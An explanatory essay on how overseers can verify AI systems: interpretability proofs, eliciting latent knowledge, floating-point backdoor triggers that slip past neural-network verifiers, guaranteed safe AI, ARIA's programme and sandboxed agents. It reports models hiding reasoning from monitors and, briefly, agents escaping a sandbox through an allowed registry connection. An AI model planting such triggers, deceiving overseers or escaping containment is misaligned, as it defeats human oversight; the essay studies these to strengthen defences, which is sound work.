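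*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to test competing explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation was enough to prove a useful guarantee. A fuller explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

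In this method, the explanation acts as a certificate that even an untrusted AI could supply, because a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

So far, people have had to write these proofs by hand for small networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them using a crosscoder, which breaks down a network's internal signals at many layers into a shared set of features. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for single layers of a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model. One reason is that features interact. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the signal at an average neuron, so a proof that considered one feature at a time left out most of it. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the signal raised this share to 80%, but also increased the error in reproducing the model's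 signals by 20%. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) more modestly proposes designing networks so that a solver can check claims about small parts of them, such as whether a part makes the same decisions as a short program.

An overseer who relies on an explanation also has to check that it fits the network. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model using features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that small changes in wording can change the labels completely. In one example, a sentence activated features about growing a pathogen, while a paraphrase activated features about workplace culture.

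For GPT-2, the proven limits on the mismatch between the model and its stand-ins were looser in later layers, where attacks also produced larger mismatches. Retraining one stand-in lowered its proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were then guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. This instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next word 21% of the time.

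### Can a weaker reasoner know what a stronger one knows?

An overseer who has verified one property of a system may still lack knowledge that the system has. A model trained on millions of programs might detect signs of a security flaw that its overseer would never notice. Paul Christiano has asked whether some way of answering questions could match the knowledge of any given system, a property he calls universality.

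Let C be any computation, such as an AI model, and let A be a procedure for answering questions, such as a large team of people with AI assistants or a debate between AI systems. A dominates C if an outside observer who saw both A's answers and whatever beliefs one could reasonably attribute to C would always rely on A's answers. A is universal if it dominates every C when given only slightly more computing power than C. Christiano compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine with only a modest slowdown.

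The hard case is knowledge that comes from search. Suppose C tries billions of image classifiers and keeps the one with the best record. Nobody understands how this classifier works, but its record is a good reason to believe its next answer. A can't ignore that answer and still dominate C, so A has to work out what the classifier has detected. In a more extreme case, C predicts the future by simulating, atom by atom, a room where two people are talking. C then implicitly contains information about their conversation, which A would have to extract from the positions of the atoms.

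Christiano regards his definition of universality as preliminary, and whether a procedure meets it depends on the observer. A debate judged by someone who knows no chemistry can't be universal from a chemist's point of view, because the chemist knows things that the judge doesn't. It isn't yet known whether any practical procedure is universal, and debates in which nobody can locate the flaw are a reason for doubt. If one is universal, the whole procedure would have slightly more computing power than the system, but the people taking part wouldn't need to.

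### Where the claim holds

Predicting everything a class of systems will do takes more computation than the systems use. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem implies that some yes-or-no questions can be answered in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in n² steps. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of another program M as input, runs M on that text for somewhat more than n² steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Any M that always finishes within n² steps therefore gives a different answer from D on M's own text, if that text is padded with enough comments. So an overseer limited to n² steps can't predict every program that uses n³.

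The theorem doesn't prevent such an overseer from verifying a particular slow program. If a program spends n³ steps on a calculation, ignores the result and prints 0, the overseer can tell from its last line that it never prints 1. An overseer can also question a stronger prover about a computation it couldn't carry out itself.

Prediction can require a longer program as well as more time. Suppose an overseer must decide, for every program of up to N bits, whether that program stops when run on its own text. The halting proof shows how to build a program, slightly longer than the overseer, that does the opposite of what the overseer predicts. If the overseer were much shorter than N bits, this program would be among those it must judge, and the overseer would judge it wrongly. The overseer must therefore be nearly N bits long.

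An overseer slightly longer than N bits can determine which of these programs stop if it contains the number that do, which fits into N + 1 bits. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop. But no algorithm can calculate this number for every N, and the waiting time grows faster than any computable function of N, so an overseer can be long enough for the task and still be useless in practice.

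Exact regulation also requires a kind of superiority, in this case in the number of available responses. Suppose an empty tank receives between 0 and 5 whole litres of water each day, and a regulator must return it to exactly 0. It needs six drain settings, one for each amount. If it can only drain 0 or 3 litres, the best it can do is leave 0, 1 or 2 litres in the tank. Ashby called the general rule the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, gives it as

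V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes, measured as the logarithms of their numbers. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. In the example without buffering, log 6 − log 2 = log 3, which corresponds to the three possible levels.

Safety usually requires keeping an outcome within limits, which is easier than achieving an exact one. If the tank may hold up to 2 litres, two drain settings are enough. An overflow pipe at the 2-litre mark keeps the water within that limit with no settings, even if 1,000 litres arrive. An off switch can handle an equally wide range of problems, as long as stopping the system is always safe and the system can't interfere with the switch.

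An overseer needs a richer language than the system's to define truth for everything the system can express. Alfred Tarski proved this in the 1930s for languages that can express ordinary arithmetic. Suppose such a language had a formula True(s) that held exactly when the sentence s was true. Gödel's methods would then give a sentence L equivalent to "True(L) does not hold". L would be true exactly when it wasn't, so no such formula exists. To define truth for all of a system's statements about arithmetic, an overseer therefore needs more than the language of arithmetic.

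Tarski's theorem still allows a language to define truth for a limited class of its own sentences. One such class is the Π₁ statements, which include the claim that a program never reaches a bad state. A single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all Π₁ statements, so the overseer can state such safety claims, and define what makes them true, in the same language the system uses.

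## From a verified property to a safe system

An overseer can have a valid proof about a system and still be wrong to call it safe. Suppose an AI agent comes with a proof that it never writes to a file outside one folder. The specification may leave out a harm people care about, such as somebody acting on a false report that the agent put in the folder. The running machine may differ from the mathematical model in the proof, for example if a faulty disk driver writes data to the wrong place. The environment may also differ from the one the proof assumes, for example if a backup program copies the folder to a public website.

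### Why "never deceives" is hard to specify

"Never writes outside this folder" is a claim about events that an operating system can observe. Every write is a request that names a file, so the specification only has to require that the file lies in the folder. But a specification that restricted only file names would still allow a write through a link inside the folder to a file elsewhere.

Nobody has a comparable list of events for "never deceives". A system can say something false by mistake or mislead with a true statement. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the system believes, which logs don't record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) accepts that a formal requirement never to lie would need a way to extract the system's beliefs. An overseer can prove narrower claims without knowing those beliefs, such as that a banking assistant never states a balance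 different from the one in the bank's database. But an assistant that meets this requirement can still talk a customer into a bad loan.

### Finding out what a system knows

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the problem of extracting an AI's beliefs. In its main example, an AI operates a vault that holds a diamond, and it chooses actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks normal, but the AI may have predicted it by working out that the theft would happen.

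The overseer could train a second network, the reporter, to read the AI's internal signals and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

- A direct translator reports what the AI's own model of the vault contains, so it answers "no" after the theft.
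- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, so it answers "yes".

The two agree whenever people judge the situation correctly, so the training data can't separate them. If the people supplying the answers are sometimes fooled, the human simulator even scores higher.

More cameras would help against a simple trick, but ARC considers them unreliable against a sophisticated enough plan. It also thinks it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

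ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*. In the first round of the contest, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, but the worst-case problem remained open. ARC's later work on heuristic arguments is partly an attempt to get around this problem. If an overseer had an explanation of why the AI normally predicts a diamond on camera, it could flag cases where the same prediction arises for a different reason, such as a photograph.

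Results on ordinary language models are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals could often still recover the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. But the researchers had planted these errors and knew the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues showed, also in 2023, that methods trained without known answers can pick up whatever feature stands out most, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt. EleutherAI, an open research group, acknowledges on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no method is certain to recover what a model knows.

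An easier approach is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer can still catch some bad plans by reading, but finding none doesn't establish that the model has none.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

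A neural network's specification can be exact and the proof correct, and the network may still break the specification when it runs. Many verifiers ignore rounding, but taking rounding into account isn't always enough. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that careful verifiers bound the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. The common 64-bit format has no room for 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. Therefore:

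(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a machine adds numbers depends on its hardware and software, and on some machines it varies from run to run. An attacker can build a unit that computes a sum whose result is 0 in one order and 1 in another, and that makes the network misbehave if the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the order that gives 1 reports that the network never misbehaves.

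Szász and colleagues planted triggers of this kind in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the trigger was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. They tried the order-based triggers in eight environments that differed in software library, processor type and the number of images processed together. One network running on a GPU got 0.11% right when it processed images singly and 98.11% right when it processed ten at a time. They then gave the networks to ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of the tool that won the verification competition:

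| What sets off the trigger | Where it became active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 1 of 2 formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

These attacks are deliberate, like a trigger hidden behind a hash function, so they matter mainly when the network comes from an untrusted developer. In that case, the overseer can fix the number format and the order of operations in deployment and use a verifier that follows both exactly, which makes interval bounds sound. Verifying the network for every possible order would be much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They also call fixed-point arithmetic a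 promising alternative because its rounding error is easier to bound.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do this for thousands of lines of tedious reasoning about one program. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection, because a small kernel can check steps that nobody reads. But De Millo and colleagues also argued that the step from an informal need to a formal specification can't itself be formal, and a kernel doesn't help with that step. This is why people still had to read the formal statement of the ETH refutation.

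The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished between a program as text for an abstract machine, which we can prove theorems about, and a program running on a physical machine, which causes physical events. No theorem guarantees that a chip will behave as its designers intended, so claims about running programs always rest partly on experience. Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter in reply, and others protested that they had never claimed otherwise.

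Fetzer's logic was right, but his conclusion is less damaging to verification than it sounds. An overseer can combine a proof about the code with well-tested evidence that the processor follows its specification, much as an engineer combines geometry with measurements of steel. The combined claim isn't certain, but the proof removes one large source of error.

In two studies of verified software, researchers found bugs only outside the parts that had been proved correct. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, they found some bugs in the unverified parts but none in the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. These were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the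 verified programs to the rest of the machine, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

### Guaranteed safe AI

For a system that acts in the physical world, a proof about its software covers only part of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to cover the system's effects as well. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world.
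- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

For a warehouse robot, the world model might give ranges for how fast people walk and how long the robot takes to stop on each kind of floor. The specification might require the probability of hitting someone to be at most one in a million per year, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot's controller meets that bound.

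Such a bound holds only if the model is right. If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

P(collision) ≤ P(collision and the model is right) + P(the model is wrong) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01.

The total is about 1%, and a stronger proof about the controller can reduce only the first, much smaller term. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in levels for this reason. The lowest level has no explicit model. Higher levels have learned simulators that nobody can interpret, then models that experts have audited, and near the top, models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law.

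Andrew Dickson argued against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. Nobody has proved that self-driving cars won't crash either, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money.

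His other objections concern what a proof about the physical world would take:

- **Models.** To predict whether a new virus is harmful, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- **Measurements.** A simulation also needs accurate data about its starting point. When researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.
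- **Help from AI.** AI may speed up the search for proofs, but Dickson saw little evidence that it would soon solve the modelling problem.
- **Identity.** A customer who receives a proof about a machine or an online chatbot can't easily tell whether it describes the one they are using.

A comment published with the post accuses Dickson of attacking a much stronger proposal than the real one. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens needs a reliable comparison with a list, but not a simulation of a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens. But Dickson also quotes a broader aim from Dalrymple and colleagues, to keep the risk of harmful uses below a stated bound, and a list can't limit the risk from a virus nobody has thought of.

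Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be complete. As with over-approximation, it can allow for more behaviour than is really possible, as long as the proof still succeeds. Other advocates add that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. Both replies work well for the warehouse robot, whose designers can limit its speed and keep people out of some areas. They are less convincing for a chatbot whose answers might mislead voters, because the harm depends on what millions of readers do next.

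Dickson's doubts about help from AI now look wrong about proofs but right about world models. AI systems write formal proofs at a scale that few people expected in 2024, but there has been no comparable progress in modelling the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research goal and notes that they are still hard to build. Learned models can be very accurate, but Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a survey of the field that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. One reason is that a planner looks for actions the model rates highly, and some actions get high ratings only because the model is wrong about them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that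 a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error between the two in some settings, but the full design is still only a proposal.

Interactive proofs for delegated computation partly answer Dickson's objection about identity. They can establish that a provider ran a stated network on a stated input, though they still take a lot of computation for the largest models. For a physical machine, someone still has to inspect the hardware.

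### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a programme that Dalrymple designed and was the first to direct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

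ARIA has since changed the plan. It cancelled a strand on training specialised AI systems because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway, as he explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, revised its aims in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from the cancelled strand to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to help it build models of drug supply chains.

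The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA attributes this to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme has moved to an area where the environment is much easier to describe. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

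### Verifying the software around a model

Overseers can already get useful proofs about the ordinary software that surrounds an AI model. For the agent restricted to one folder, the operator can run the model in an isolated compartment whose only exit is a small program, the gate, that holds a list of permissions. The proof then has to establish three things:

1. The compartment has no other exit.
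2. The gate grants only requests that the list permits.
3. Nothing the model does can change the list.

As with the robot's shield, none of these claims refers to the model's weights or beliefs, so the proof remains valid if the operator installs a far more capable model.

A US defence research programme called HACMS tested this kind of isolation on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Attackers received full control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer and couldn't get from there to the flight controls. The main obstacle to wider use has been the amount of work required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, notes that CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. AI systems are now quickly reducing that work, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest.

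Security specialists rate this work as important, though not as their first priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. It ranks permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, including these two.

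ARIA cites estimates that only 30–40% of losses from cyberattacks come from attacks on code alone, so even perfect software wouldn't prevent most of the losses. The rest involve methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers. Similarly, a model in a verified compartment can still try to persuade the person who reads its output. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but complains that many papers claim too much for it.

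The permissions can also be wrong. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through the package registry, they used a connection that the sandbox allowed. A valid proof that they could reach only the registry wouldn't have stopped them. ARIA's call therefore pairs teams of builders, who write the proofs, with an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks on a component and its proof, and the attackers then have a week to break it. The builders spend the final week reviewing the attackers' report, working out how to improve their process and choosing their next target.
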